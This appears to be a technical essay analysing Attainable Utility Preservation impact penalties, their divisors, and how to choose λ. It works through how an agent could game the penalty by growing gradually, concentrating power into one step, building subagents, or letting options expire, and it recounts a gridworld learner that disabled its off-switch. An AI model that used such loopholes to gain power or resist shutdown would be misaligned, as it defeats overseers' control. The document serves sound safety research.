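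With a fixed unit, splitting a gain into smaller steps doesn't lower the total penalty. If the unit stays at 1, the steps from 1 to 100 add up to 99 however small they are, because each is divided by the same number. In his 2018 essay, Turner used the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, to show more generally that judging a plan in finer steps never lowers the sum of the changes. For example, going from 1 to 100 by way of 40 and then 30 adds up to 39 + 10 + 70 = 119. The paperclip unit in that essay never rises, so an agent can't use its own growth to reduce the penalty on later growth. Turner expected the penalty for general self-improvement to be large, and thought the agent would make only the minimal improvements its task required.

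The figure of 4.6λ assumes that idling for one step loses the agent little reward, so that Q_R(s,∅) is close to what the agent can currently attain. It also assumes that the agent grows slowly, over 463 steps, and it ignores discounting. Discounting would shrink the later penalties, but it would also shrink the delayed benefits of growth. At γ = 0.99, a benefit that arrives after 463 steps is worth less than 1% of its undiscounted value, so an agent wouldn't grow that slowly. Growing in ten steps achieves most of the reduction in penalty, and the delay lowers the value of the benefit by about 10%.

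The calculation also assumes that attainable reward stays below its ceiling. An agent that starts at half the ceiling can at most double its attainable reward, for a penalty of λ in one step or 0.69λ in very small steps. An agent that starts at 90% of the ceiling can reach it for a penalty of about 0.11λ in one step and only slightly less in many. Splitting the gain into small steps therefore reduces the penalty most for an agent that starts out weak, while one near the ceiling incurs a small penalty either way.

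Attainable reward assumes optimal behaviour, so if an agent knows it can grow a hundredfold, its attainable reward already includes the gains from that growth. As one commenter objected, a perfect planner's attainable reward in a predictable world doesn't jump when it carries out its plan.

The totals in the table still hold for such an agent if each opportunity disappears when the agent idles. With 463 opportunities in a row, each adding 1% to what the agent will eventually collect, it loses about 1% by missing one, and the penalties again add up to about 4.6λ. A single opportunity to grow a hundredfold that disappears in the same way has a penalty of 99λ. But if the opportunity stays open, the agent loses almost nothing by idling, because it can act one step later. At γ = 0.99 the penalty is then about 0.01λ, even for seizing control of everything in one action. The same weakness in the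 one-step comparison let the 2019 learner disable its off-switch, and Turner meant his replacement divisor, the loss from waiting, to correct it.

### Two agents, one growing agent and changing estimates

Attainable reward can differ between two agents, or it can change for one agent as it becomes more able or revises its estimates during training. The same λ restrains an agent differently in each case.

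Suppose two robots have just been switched on, and one can attain a reward of 10 while the other can attain 1,000. Each receives a penalty of λ for doubling the reward it can attain. If designers test a value of λ on the weaker robot and then use it on the stronger one, the stronger robot can increase its attainable reward by a hundred times as much for the same penalty, even though neither robot has manipulated anything.

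Attainable reward can be high because the task is easy, even if the agent isn't powerful. An agent that has to keep a light on might expect 0.95 of the maximum reward from the start. Taking control of the power grid could raise this to 1, for a penalty of 0.05λ/0.95, or about 0.05λ. If the same agent had to cure a disease and its attainable reward were 0.01, reading a textbook that raised it to 0.02 would incur a penalty of λ. With the same λ, the penalty for reading the textbook is about nineteen times as large as the penalty for taking control of the power grid.

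An agent that can increase its attainable reward during a task can choose its own divisor. If it gradually multiplies its attainable reward by k, the penalty is λ ln k, so each doubling adds about 0.69λ, whether from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. This growth also reduces the penalty for later actions. Suppose an agent that can attain 1 has to take 50 actions, each of which moves its attainable reward up or down by 0.1. The total penalty is 5λ. If the agent first grows tenfold in small steps, the penalty is 2.3λ for the growth and 0.01λ for each action, or 2.8λ in total. The agent therefore has a reason to gain power even if the task doesn't require any. If the divisor were fixed at 1, the growth would add 9λ and the penalty for the 50 actions would still be 5λ.

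During training, the agent's estimates can change even when its real opportunities don't. In Turner and colleagues' 2019 method, the agent updates its auxiliary values and its values for the modified reward in the same step, so both the penalty and the scale are calculated from estimates that are still changing. Dividing by the scale corrects the penalty if all the estimates are too low by the same factor. Suppose the true values are 45 after acting and 50 after idling, but the agent currently estimates 4.5 and 5. The scaled penalty is 0.1 in both cases, whereas the undivided penalty would be 0.5 instead of 5. Early in training, though, the errors are seldom this uniform, and λ multiplies whatever ratio they produce.

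This problem is worse with the agent's own reward than with random auxiliary rewards. The random functions in the gridworlds gave some reward in almost every state, so all the estimates started to rise early. If the estimates start at zero, as they often do, a primary reward given only at the goal leaves them all at zero until the agent gets there. Q-learning then passes the value back one step at a time. After the agent has reached the goal once, its estimate for the last move is positive, but its estimate for idling next to the goal stays at zero until it has tried idling there. The scaled penalty for that last move, the most useful one in the task, then has a zero denominator. Designers could add a small constant to the divisor, but they would have to choose its size in units of reward.

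The 2019 convergence proof covers only the end of this process. It also assumes that the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. The experiments used a constant rate of 1, which does no harm where an action always has the same result. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues avoided the moving target by learning the auxiliary values first and keeping them fixed while they trained the agent on the modified reward. Doing the same with the agent's own reward would be safe only in a simulation, because the agent would first have to learn to maximize that reward without any penalty, which is what the penalty is supposed to prevent.

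Training algorithms can also divide rewards, which can cancel the weight on an auxiliary term. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), which is not about AUP, analyses a model that earns its main reward when its answer agrees with the majority of a group of answers, plus a small bonus weighted by λ. The training algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If all the answers agree, they all get the same main reward and only the bonuses differ. Suppose the bonuses are 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. At λ = 0.1 the rewards differ from their average by 0.04 and 0.02, and at λ = 0.01 by 0.004 and 0.002. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so λ cancels and the training signal is about 1.1, 0.55, −0.55 and −1.1 in both cases. When some answers disagree with the majority, the main reward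 also contributes to the spread, and λ generally matters again.

An AUP agent whose training normalizes rewards in this way would have the same problem whenever the actions in a batch differ only in their penalties. On a long walk to a distant goal, for example, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 might leave the agent's training signal almost unchanged, whatever divisor the formula uses.

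## Dividing by what the agent loses by waiting

Turner's replacement divisor is the difference between what the agent could attain by acting optimally at once and what it could attain by idling for one step first:

V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅)

This is the *loss from waiting*. The old divisor, Q_R(s,∅), grew whenever the agent became more able, while the loss from waiting grows only when more depends on the agent's next step. Putting it into the formula gives what Turner numbers as equation 4:

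λ · |E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)]| / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅))

As before, s′ is the state after the action and s″ the state after idling.

The old divisor gave a penalty of only about 0.01λ for seizing control of everything when the agent could still do so one step later. Suppose γ is 0.99, and seizing control earns nothing in itself but lets the agent attain 100 from the next step onwards. If the agent idles, it can attain 99 from the next step, so the difference is 1. The loss from waiting is 99 − 98.01 = 0.99, so the penalty under equation 4 is 1.01λ. When the agent can safely postpone an opportunity, the numerator and the denominator are both small.

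### Counting only increases

An agent that works more gently than it could will often lower the reward it could attain, and Turner didn't want to discourage that. His final formula, equation 5, therefore counts a change only if it is an increase:

λ · max(E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅))

The new divisor makes this change nearly necessary. Under the old divisor, the penalty for reaching a goal worth 1 that ends the episode and would still be there next step was about λ. The agent loses only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 by waiting, so equation 4 would raise that penalty to 100λ, while equation 5 reduces it to zero.

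The denominator can't be negative, because V_R(s) is the value of the best action and idling is one of the actions. It is zero when idling is optimal, and in that case the agent does nothing under Turner's rule. An agent can exploit this by building a *subagent*, a second machine that pursues R whenever the first one idles. Idling is then optimal, and the later penalties disappear.

### Rescaling and shifting the reward

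Multiplying R by 10 multiplies both differences by 10, so their ratio doesn't change. The designers therefore still have to raise λ tenfold along with R.

Adding a constant b to the reward at every step raises every attainable reward by b/(1 − γ). The constant now cancels because both the numerator and the denominator are differences, whereas it didn't when the divisor was an attainable reward. The new divisor also works where attainable reward is negative. In the earlier task with a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.01 for every step before it, an agent 100 moves away can attain about −0.26, and dividing by that turned the penalty into a bonus. The agent's loss from waiting is positive, about 0.0074, and the penalty for a step towards the goal is 1.01λ, the same as for an agent five moves away.

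The cancellation assumes that the episode never ends. If it can end, adding a constant changes the task. With an extra reward of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, staying in the episode forever is worth 10, so an agent has no reason to finish for a goal worth 1.

### Is the penalty at most λ?

Turner remarks that the penalty in equation 5 is generally no more than λ. Whether it is depends on how the best action divides its benefit between now and later. Let D be the gain in expected future value from taking the best action instead of waiting, and let ΔR be the extra reward it earns immediately. The value of the best action is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the value of idling has the same form. Subtracting one from the other gives

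V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅) = ΔR + γD

so the penalty for the best action, when D is positive, is

λ · D / (ΔR + γD)

The table gives this penalty for D = 1 and γ = 0.99.

| Immediate advantage ΔR | Loss from waiting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.50λ |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.67λ |
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.01λ |
| −0.5 | 0.49 | 2.04λ |
| −0.9 | 0.09 | 11.1λ |

With no immediate advantage, the penalty is λ/γ, which is barely above λ at γ = 0.99 but 2λ at γ = 0.5. It falls to λ or below once ΔR is at least (1 − γ)D, or 0.01 here. Turner's remark is nearly right for actions that earn as much now as idling would. The penalty is at most λ/γ for all such actions, including ones that aren't optimal, because no action can be worth more than the best one.

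Investments can push the penalty above the ceiling. An agent that spends 0.5 today on a tool that will bring in 1 from tomorrow gains 0.49 overall and incurs a penalty of about 2λ. If the tool were free, the overall gain would be larger and the penalty half as big. The penalty grows without limit as an investment gets closer to just breaking even. It's hard to see why a measure of power should behave this way, since the tool gives the agent the same abilities whatever it cost.

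### A penalty for making progress

In many tasks the reward depends only on the current state, so the agent's action doesn't affect the reward it earns at that moment. ΔR is then zero at every step, and an agent that follows the optimal policy for R incurs a penalty of λ/γ at each step, provided idling is never optimal. Over an infinite future, the discounted sum of these penalties is λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or about 101λ at γ = 0.99. One commenter on Turner's essay left out the discount factor when adding up the penalties and concluded that the total is infinite, so the agent could never commit to the optimal policy.

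The conclusion still holds in a weaker form. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can earn at most 100 in total, so it has negative value at any λ above 0.99. The total penalty is the same whether the optimal policy involves seizing power or watering plants. The commenter thought this made equation 5 look less like a measure of impact and more like *satisficing*, settling for a result that is good enough, or *quantilization*, picking at random from the best few percent of actions.

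The size of the penalty per step also means that λ must be small for the agent to attempt long tasks. Suppose an agent must make 40 ordinary moves before the one that reaches a goal worth 1, again at γ = 0.99. Each move has a penalty of λ/γ, so the agent sets out only if λ is below about 0.02. With SCALE as the divisor and a scaled penalty of 0.01 per harmless move, the limit on λ was about 0.67.

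Another reader worried that the agent would stick to small immediate rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 every time and has no penalty because it doesn't change what the agent can attain later. A job takes five steps, gives a reward of 10 on the last one and can then start again. Without discounting, the job yields 10 in the time that the simple action yields 5. But each of the job's four preparatory steps has a penalty of λ, so the job is worth 10 − 4λ, and the agent repeats the simple action at any λ above 1.25. The job might need no resources beyond what the agent already has.

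A third reader asked how an agent rewarded for paperclips would move its arm towards the wire, when that step earns nothing and only improves its prospects. Turner answered that an optimal agent adds up reward over time, so it can take a step that earns nothing in order to earn reward later. But he agreed that the step might incur a heavy penalty. He called it weird that the formula penalizes an agent for moving towards its objective, and gave this as one reason he wasn't satisfied with equation 5. He had intended the agent to carry out plans with roughly the resources it already has. By then he had also come to think it was better to penalize the average gain over a set of auxiliary goals than to penalize gains in the agent's own attainable reward.

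### The off-switch test

Turner checked equation 5 on the off-switch level from the 2019 gridworlds. The earlier learner, which compared actions one step ahead and divided by SCALE, disabled the switch and finished the level at any λ up to 1. Under equation 5, the agent resists shutdown only if λ is 0.125 or less. Its penalty comes from the moves it makes before reaching the goal, since finishing is no longer penalized.

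The lower threshold means that the agent accepts shutdown over a wider range of λ. But the formula suggests that the threshold has little to do with the switch. Every move toward the goal incurs a penalty of λ/γ, whether it disables the switch or crosses an empty cell. At the 2019 default γ of 0.996, a route with eight moves would give a threshold of about 0.122, and one with sixteen would give about 0.06. Turner doesn't state the length of the route, but if this explanation is right, moving the goal farther away would make the agent look safer without changing how it treats shutdown.

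The new divisor also removes a useful property of SCALE. With SCALE, the penalty for preventing a shutdown that has probability p equals the odds, p/(1 − p), so the penalty is largest when people are most likely to switch the agent off. Suppose an agent can attain 100 if it stays on, and its best action now is to prevent the shutdown. The gain in future value is 100p and the loss from waiting is 99p, so p cancels and the penalty is 1.01λ whether the shutdown has a 1% or a 99% chance of happening.

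The level doesn't test whether equation 5 leaves the agent able to do anything useful, because an agent passes by letting itself be shut down, which an agent that never acts would also do. The commenter who had described the virus laboratory thought this single test was far from sufficient. She proposed an environment with three possible outcomes, in which the agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, does so while taking over the world, or does nothing. A good formula should produce the first outcome for some range of λ, and not just switch between the other two. Turner left open whether equation 5 encourages mild policies in rich environments.

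### Concentrating opportunity into one step

With the old divisor, the penalty for raising attainable reward from 0.5 to 0.9 was eight times the penalty for raising it from 0.9 to 0.99, although Turner considers the second rise more dangerous. With the new divisor, if each rise takes a single step and is the best thing the agent can do, both have a penalty of about λ. At λ = 0.2, the agent accepts the first rise, which gains 0.4, and rejects the second, which gains 0.09, as Turner wanted.

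The agent can upset this order if it can influence how much depends on a single step. Suppose an action raises what the agent can attain by 0.05, ignoring the small effect of γ. If this is the best action available, the agent loses 0.05 by waiting and the penalty is the full λ. If another available action raises the loss from waiting to 0.5, the penalty for the same gain of 0.05 is a tenth of λ. One commenter argued that the agent therefore has a reason to concentrate the power of its actions into particular time steps. His example was an agent that gives up the ability to colonize distant galaxies in order to gain total control of the Milky Way with a small penalty.

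An agent would create an opportunity worth 0.5 and then pass it up for one worth 0.05 because V_R measures what the agent could attain if it pursued R with no penalty. Colonizing distant galaxies might take thousands of steps, each penalized, so the penalized agent would never do it, but the option still counts in full towards V_R. Suppose the agent arranges for the option to expire unless it starts on the distant galaxies at the next step. Idling then loses the option, which makes the denominator enormous. Taking control of the Milky Way loses it too, so the numerator contains only what that control adds compared with idling, and the penalty is small.

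An agent can also lower its total penalty without a decoy, by concentrating its gains in one step. Ten steps that each gain 0.05, each the best action at the time, have a total penalty of 10λ, while a single step that gains 0.5 has a penalty of λ. For an agent that grows a hundredfold, the old divisor gave a penalty of 99λ for one leap and 4.6λ for 463 steps of 1%. Under equation 5, if growing is always the best action and earns nothing immediately, the leap has a penalty of 1.01λ and the 463 steps add up to about 468λ before discounting. The new divisor therefore favors sudden growth over gradual growth, which is probably worse than the reverse because people have less time to notice sudden growth and respond.

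Turner gave three replies. First, designers can bound the reward between 0 and 1, which rules out rewards so large that everything else looks negligible. Second, he thought there would be a buffer, a range of λ in which a reasonable plan is already optimal and a catastrophic one isn't. He argued that reasonable plans can usually earn the agent at least about 20% of its maximum reward. For example, an agent might expect a 40% chance that people will let it collect 95% of the maximum in exchange for doing what they want, for an expected 38% of the maximum. Third, designers can test for strange incentives instead of relying on intuition alone.

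Bounding the reward helps least, because the penalty depends on a ratio. The gains of 0.05 and 0.5 already lie between 0 and 1, and they are enough to cut the penalty tenfold. Turner himself pointed out a gap in the argument from reasonable plans. It isn't clear what the agent will do if it expects very little reward from cooperating, perhaps because it thinks a catastrophe is coming anyway. Experiments could show how often agents find such tricks, although small gridworlds offer few chances to make a large option expire at a planned time.

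### Is the denominator arbitrary?

More generally, the same commenter thought that many of Turner's choices were ad hoc, because the result Turner wanted didn't strongly constrain them. For instance, the penalty grows in proportion to the scaled gain, but it could have been almost any increasing function. Each patch fixed the last known problem, and the commenter had little confidence that the series of patches would end.

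Turner conceded the point for the denominator but disputed it for the other changes. In his view, tracking R itself, leaving out immediate reward and ignoring decreases all follow from the idea that the agent should pursue its objective without becoming more able to pursue it. He had arrived at the denominator by asking what rescaling would make sense across situations without letting the agent shrink its penalty at will. He added that he didn't consider equation 5 safe enough for a highly capable system.

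One could avoid the choice by using a constant. The commenter who had added up the penalties tried this in a simplified world where nothing is random, reward depends only on the state and the no-op leaves everything exactly as it was. If the agent never takes an action worse than idling, the increases at successive steps mostly cancel, because the value the agent reaches at one step is the value it starts from at the next. Apart from a fixed amount that depends on the starting state, what remains is a charge in every later state s of

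λ · (1 − γ)/γ · V_R(s)

At λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent in a state from which it could attain 50 is penalized by about 0.5 per step for as long as it stays there. The penalty is proportional to how good the agent's state is. The commenter didn't think this measured power either, but it does at least grow with the reward the agent can attain, unlike equation 5.

### Errors in learned values

A divisor made of differences can be unreliable in practice because the agent has to subtract two learned values that may be large and nearly equal, and a small error in either can change the result completely.

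Suppose the best action is worth 10 and idling first is worth 9.9, with γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward. The next states are worth about 10.1 and 10, so the numerator is 0.101 and the correct penalty is 1.01λ. The table shows what happens when only the agent's estimate of Q_R(s,∅) is wrong.

| Estimated value of idling | Loss from waiting | Penalty, new divisor | Penalty, old divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
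| 9.85 | 0.15 | 0.67λ | 0.0103λ |
| 9.90 (correct) | 0.10 | 1.01λ | 0.0102λ |
| 9.95 | 0.05 | 2.02λ | 0.0102λ |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 10.1λ | 0.0101λ |
| 10.01 | 0 | Agent does nothing | 0.0101λ |

An error of half a percent doubles the penalty, and an error of just over one percent makes idling look optimal, so the agent stops working. Errors of this size hardly change the old divisor. SCALE also had trouble with small denominators, but only when idling would leave the agent with almost nothing. The loss from waiting is small even in ordinary states. For a task the agent can postpone, it is about (1 − γ) times what the agent can attain, so an agent that can attain 10 has a loss of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. An agent with a longer horizon therefore needs more accurate estimates.

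Counting only increases biases the penalty upward. If an action leaves the agent's prospects the same as idling would, the errors in the two estimates should cancel on average, but the formula keeps only the positive differences. If each of the two next-state values has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average counted increase is 0.028. Dividing by a loss from waiting of 0.1 gives an average penalty of 0.28λ for an action that changes nothing.

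An agent does better if it calculates both differences from the same estimates. If it computes each action's value as the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, an error in the value of s″ affects the numerator and the denominator together. When there is no immediate advantage, the penalty for the best-looking action stays at λ/γ however wrong the estimates are. The agent may still be wrong about which action is best, and it needs a model of what each action leads to, which the 2019 learner didn't have.

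Early in training, an agent whose estimates all start at zero sees no loss from waiting in any state, so under Turner's rule it does nothing. It would have to explore at random to learn otherwise. The 2019 convergence proof doesn't cover a scaling term that can reach zero. Designers could add a floor to the denominator, but a floor large enough to absorb the errors would bring back the problem that the new divisor was meant to solve. With 0.1 added, the penalty in the example above falls from 1.01λ to 0.5λ. At γ = 0.999, where both differences are about 0.01, it falls to about 0.09λ.

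### Comparing with a random action

Everything in equation 5 depends on what would happen if the agent idled. Turner described the choice of the no-op as the only remaining arbitrary part of the design, but wrote that a randomly selected action would do just as well unless the baseline systematically helps the agent attain more reward.

A commenter suggested that a random baseline might even be an improvement, since an agent would find it harder to set things up so that the baseline action did its work for it. Turner was wary, saying it seemed like the kind of clever idea that goes wrong in a hidden way. If the agent can predict the random action, it can steer into a state where that action happens to be nearly optimal. It would still be penalized for doing better than the random action, but not for gaining slightly less, which could still be a great deal of power.

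The commenter replied that the agent can use the average value over all its actions in place of Q_R(s,∅), so nobody needs to draw an action and there is nothing to predict. He later concluded that this doesn't stop manipulation if there are many actions, because the agent can arrange for most of them to have the effect it wants.

Averaging also removes a basic property of the penalty, that it is zero for doing nothing. Suppose an agent has ten actions, with no immediate rewards and negligible discounting. The best one leads to a state worth 10, one drives the agent off a cliff to a state worth 0, and the other eight, including the no-op, lead to states worth 9.9. The average is 8.92, so the loss compared with the baseline is 1.08. The best action has a penalty of λ, as it would with the no-op as the baseline. But idling now counts as a gain of 0.98 over the average, so it has a penalty of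 0.91λ. Choosing to idle therefore reduces the penalty by less than a tenth instead of removing it entirely, only because an action the agent would never take leads off a cliff.

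## Choosing λ once the penalty has a unit

With a good scaling term, a penalty of 1 means roughly the same thing in different states, but designers still have to choose λ, the amount of reward to subtract per unit of penalty. They can seldom calculate the right λ in advance, because it depends on which plans the agent will find and how much reward those plans earn. The natural approach is to start with a λ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful.

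Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, described this procedure for impact penalties in general, before AUP existed, and doubted that it was safe because designers have little idea how fast to lower the weight. Designers might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip the useful settings and reach a dangerous one.

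Engineers usually tune a penalty weight by training at several values and comparing the results. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains therapy chatbots with a reward that subtracts a penalty for unsafe replies from a score for therapeutic skill. Its developers tried weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Without the penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 13% to 43%. The two largest weights often pushed the total reward below zero early on and made training unstable, so the developers chose 0.1. A sweep like this includes settings that turn out to be unsafe, which is acceptable if the bad replies never reach a patient. It isn't acceptable if a single run of the agent can do irreparable damage, so in that case the right λ should be approached only from the strict side.

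Starting strict assumes that stricter settings are safer, which isn't always true of trained models. *BSO* (2026), which presents a method for making language models both helpful and harmless, varied a safety penalty from 5 to 50 on a small model. Low penalties barely improved harmlessness, 30 gave the best results, and from 40 upwards the results got worse because the model became more avoidant without becoming more harmless. The assumption does hold for an agent that always finds the best plan for its objective, the kind Turner considered in 2020 when he worked out how to relax λ safely.

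### Which plan wins at each setting

Turner compares whole plans. Each plan has a utility between 0 and 1, according to the reward function the designers wrote, and an impact of zero or more. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

utility − impact/ρ

where ρ is the exchange rate between impact and utility, and λ = 1/ρ. Raising ρ makes the agent bolder. For the agents in the gridworlds, a plan's utility would be its total discounted reward from the starting state, and its impact would be the total discounted penalty before multiplying by λ.

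Suppose an agent has three plans. Doing nothing has a utility of 0 and an impact of 0. A useful plan has a utility of 0.6 and an impact of 1. A catastrophe has an impact of 10 and, because the reward function is wrong, a utility of 1. The table shows what each plan is worth to the agent at four values of λ.

| ρ | λ | Doing nothing | Useful plan | Catastrophe | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
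| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −9 | Doing nothing |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | −4 | Useful plan |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Useful plan |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.6 | Catastrophe |

A plan with more utility and more impact beats another plan when ρ exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. The useful plan therefore beats doing nothing when ρ exceeds 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, and the catastrophe beats the useful plan when ρ exceeds (10 − 1)/(1 − 0.6) = 22.5. The catastrophe beats doing nothing once ρ passes 10, but the agent still prefers the useful plan until ρ reaches 22.5.

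Turner explains this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for an hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four hours, or $11.25 an hour on average. But compared with mowing the lawn, the round brings in only $25 more for three more hours, or $8.33 an hour. Someone who values an hour at $10 should therefore mow the lawn. Turner proves that these deals always get worse as ρ rises, because the agent has already taken the best ones.

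He also proves that each plan is optimal over at most one unbroken range of ρ. When ρ is low enough, the agent picks the best plan among those with the least impact, which normally means doing nothing, and when ρ is high enough, it acts as if there were no penalty. Raising ρ never makes it switch to a plan with less impact.

### The buffer between useful and catastrophic settings

Turner defended equation 5 by appealing to a *buffer* between the setting at which a satisfactory plan becomes optimal and the setting at which a catastrophe does. If a satisfactory plan is optimal by ρ₁ and no catastrophe can be optimal before ρ₂, the buffer is α when ρ₂ is at least (1 + α)ρ₁. In the example, ρ₂/ρ₁ = 22.5/1.67 = 13.5, so the buffer is 12.5.

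Real designers don't have a list of all the plans, so Turner proves a criterion, his Theorem 11, that needs only four numbers:

- C, the least impact that any catastrophe could have
- S, the most impact that a satisfactory plan would have
- h, the utility of the best satisfactory plan
- l, the lowest utility that the designers would call satisfactory

The best satisfactory plan is worth at least h − S/ρ to the agent, and a plan that falls short of satisfactory is worth less than l. Once ρ reaches S/(h − l), the agent therefore won't choose a plan with a utility below l. A catastrophe is worth at most 1 − C/ρ, and doing nothing is worth at least 0, so no catastrophe can win until ρ passes C. Dividing C by S/(h − l) gives the simple criterion, which guarantees a buffer of α if

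(C/S) · (h − l) ≥ 1 + α

The refined criterion compares the catastrophe with a barely satisfactory plan instead of with doing nothing. A catastrophe then can't win until ρ passes (C − S)/(1 − l), and the condition becomes

(C/S − 1) · (h − l)/(1 − l) ≥ 1 + α

In Turner's example, a catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in utility. The simple criterion gives 10 × 0.3 = 3, and subtracting 1 leaves a buffer of 2, as he states. For the refined criterion he also assumes that the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, which gives 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5. He reports this as the buffer, but it is the ratio of the thresholds, and by his own definition the buffer is 3.5.

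One of his exercises applies the definition correctly, but another contains a larger error. For an impact ratio of 7 and a utility difference of 0.5, the essay gives a buffer of 13. The simple criterion gives 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, and 13 comes from dividing 7 by 0.5 instead of multiplying. A designer who copied that step would think the safe range was four times as wide as the criterion guarantees.

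The guarantee depends heavily on the impact ratio, C/S. The table keeps the satisfactory plans between 0.4 and 0.7, as in Turner's example.

| Impact ratio | Ratio of thresholds, simple | Buffer, simple | Ratio of thresholds, refined | Buffer, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Both criteria are cautious. The argument already relies on a plan with a utility of 0.7 and an impact of at most S. The catastrophe can't score higher than that plan until ρ passes 9S/0.3 = 30S. The satisfactory range starts by 3.33S, so with this comparison the ratio is 9 and the buffer is 8.

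The theorem assumes that utility lies between 0 and 1, that no catastrophe has an impact below C, and that the agent picks the plan the formula ranks highest. It also needs a plan that reaches h. If the best available plan had a utility of 0.45 and an impact of 1, and a harmless plan offered 0.39, the agent would prefer the better plan only once ρ passed 1/0.06 = 16.7, not 3.33. Every plan's utility and impact must also stay the same while the designers change ρ.

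If these assumptions hold, the designers may not need to relax ρ gradually. They can set it to S/(h − l) on the first try and get a satisfactory plan. For C = 10 and S = 1, ρ is 3.33, well below any setting at which a catastrophic plan could score highest.

### Why the first setting needs an absolute unit

Measuring every impact in a different unit changes the thresholds but not the buffer, which is a ratio. Turner poses this as a puzzle about a team that has proved a buffer of 1 and plans to start at ρ = 1 and raise it modestly. Suppose the unit is a hundred times larger than in the example, so the useful plan has an impact of 0.01 and the catastrophe 0.1. The buffer is still 12.5, but the agent now chooses the useful plan from ρ = 0.0167 and the catastrophe from ρ = 0.225, so starting at ρ = 1 causes the catastrophe on the first run.

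Turner proposes starting with ρ equal to the impact of making one paperclip, the unit from his 2018 proposal, and raising it by that amount each time. If a paperclip has a thousandth of the useful plan's impact, the agent starts to do useful work after about 1,670 steps and reaches the catastrophe after 22,500, whatever the unit. Doubling ρ each time reaches the useful range after 11 steps. Multiplying ρ by a factor smaller than 1 + α can't skip the useful range, which is wider than the step.

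Lowering λ by a fixed amount doesn't give this protection. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that with a fixed step, the designers might always jump from a λ that leads to inaction to one that leads to unsafe behaviour. Suppose the useful plan has an impact of 100 and the catastrophe 1,000, with the same buffer of 12.5 as before. The agent chooses the useful plan when λ is between 0.00044 and 0.006. If the designers start at 1 and subtract 0.01 each time, the agent still does nothing at 0.01, and the next setting is 0, which removes the penalty.

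Giving the penalty a clear unit doesn't determine the starting value of λ, because λ is an amount of reward. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change one feature of their environment while leaving the others alone. It divides the penalty for each feature by that feature's range, so no single feature can contribute more than λ. It still uses a λ of 10 for two of its training methods and 2 for a third. Each method defines the agent's reward differently, so a penalty with a fixed range may not have the same weight relative to the reward in all three.

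### What happens when the scale moves

The theorem assumes that impacts stay fixed, but some of the divisors proposed for AUP change as the agent acts. Suppose the catastrophe's measured impact falls from 10 to 2 while the useful plan's stays at 1. The catastrophe now wins once ρ exceeds (2 − 1)/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 instead of 22.5, and the buffer shrinks from 12.5 to 0.5. If the designers had chosen ρ = 10, which looked safe, the catastrophe is now worth 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 to the agent and the useful plan only 0.5, so the agent switches to the catastrophe even though ρ hasn't changed. At ρ = 10, the switch happens as soon as the catastrophe's measured impact falls below 5.

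A change that affects all plans equally is nearly as dangerous. If both impacts fall to a fifth of their values, 0.2 and 2, the thresholds fall to 0.33 and 4.5. Their ratio is still 13.5, so the buffer hasn't changed, but ρ = 10 is now above the catastrophe's threshold instead of below it. A divisor that grows with the agent's abilities can cause this by shrinking every later penalty. Designers could freeze the divisor at the value it had when they chose ρ, but the penalty would then stop adapting to new situations.

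The divisor also affects how large the impact ratio can be. Under SCALE, finishing an episode counts as an impact of 1, so an agent that first destroys 90% of its abilities in one action has only about 1.9 times the impact of an agent that just finishes. According to the table, a ratio that low provides no guarantee.

When the penalty is divided by attainable reward, increasing that reward a hundredfold in one step has an impact of 99, but doing so in steps of 1% has a total impact of about 4.6. If the useful plan has an impact of 1 and the satisfactory plans span 0.3 in utility, taking the smaller steps lowers the simple criterion's ratio of thresholds from about 30 to 1.4.

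The loss from waiting does worst on this test. A single leap to complete control has an impact of about 1, while a careful ten-step plan, with each step the best available, has an impact of about 10. If the leap has a utility of 1 and the careful plan 0.6, no value of ρ makes the agent choose the careful plan. Relaxing ρ from a strict value moves the agent from doing nothing straight to the leap as soon as ρ passes 1, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared.

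### Who knows the impact ratio?

Turner acknowledges that designers will have to estimate the ratio informally, but he thinks informal reasoning about the right quantity is better than a vague feeling that the penalty is probably severe enough. He expects a high ratio if catastrophes require the agent to gain, for example, ten times as much power as reasonable plans do. That assumption is plausible for an agent that takes over a country, but less so for one that lets a virus out of a laboratory.

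Lindner and colleagues give an example in which the ratio is below 1. An AI runs a chemical plant and can choose between reactions with different waste products. Its penalty depends on the mass of the waste, so it prefers a reaction that makes a little toxic waste to one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. A high λ leaves the plant idle, but at a lower λ the plant may poison its surroundings. AUP would do better if the auxiliary goals depended on clean surroundings, but it is hard to verify in advance that random goals do.

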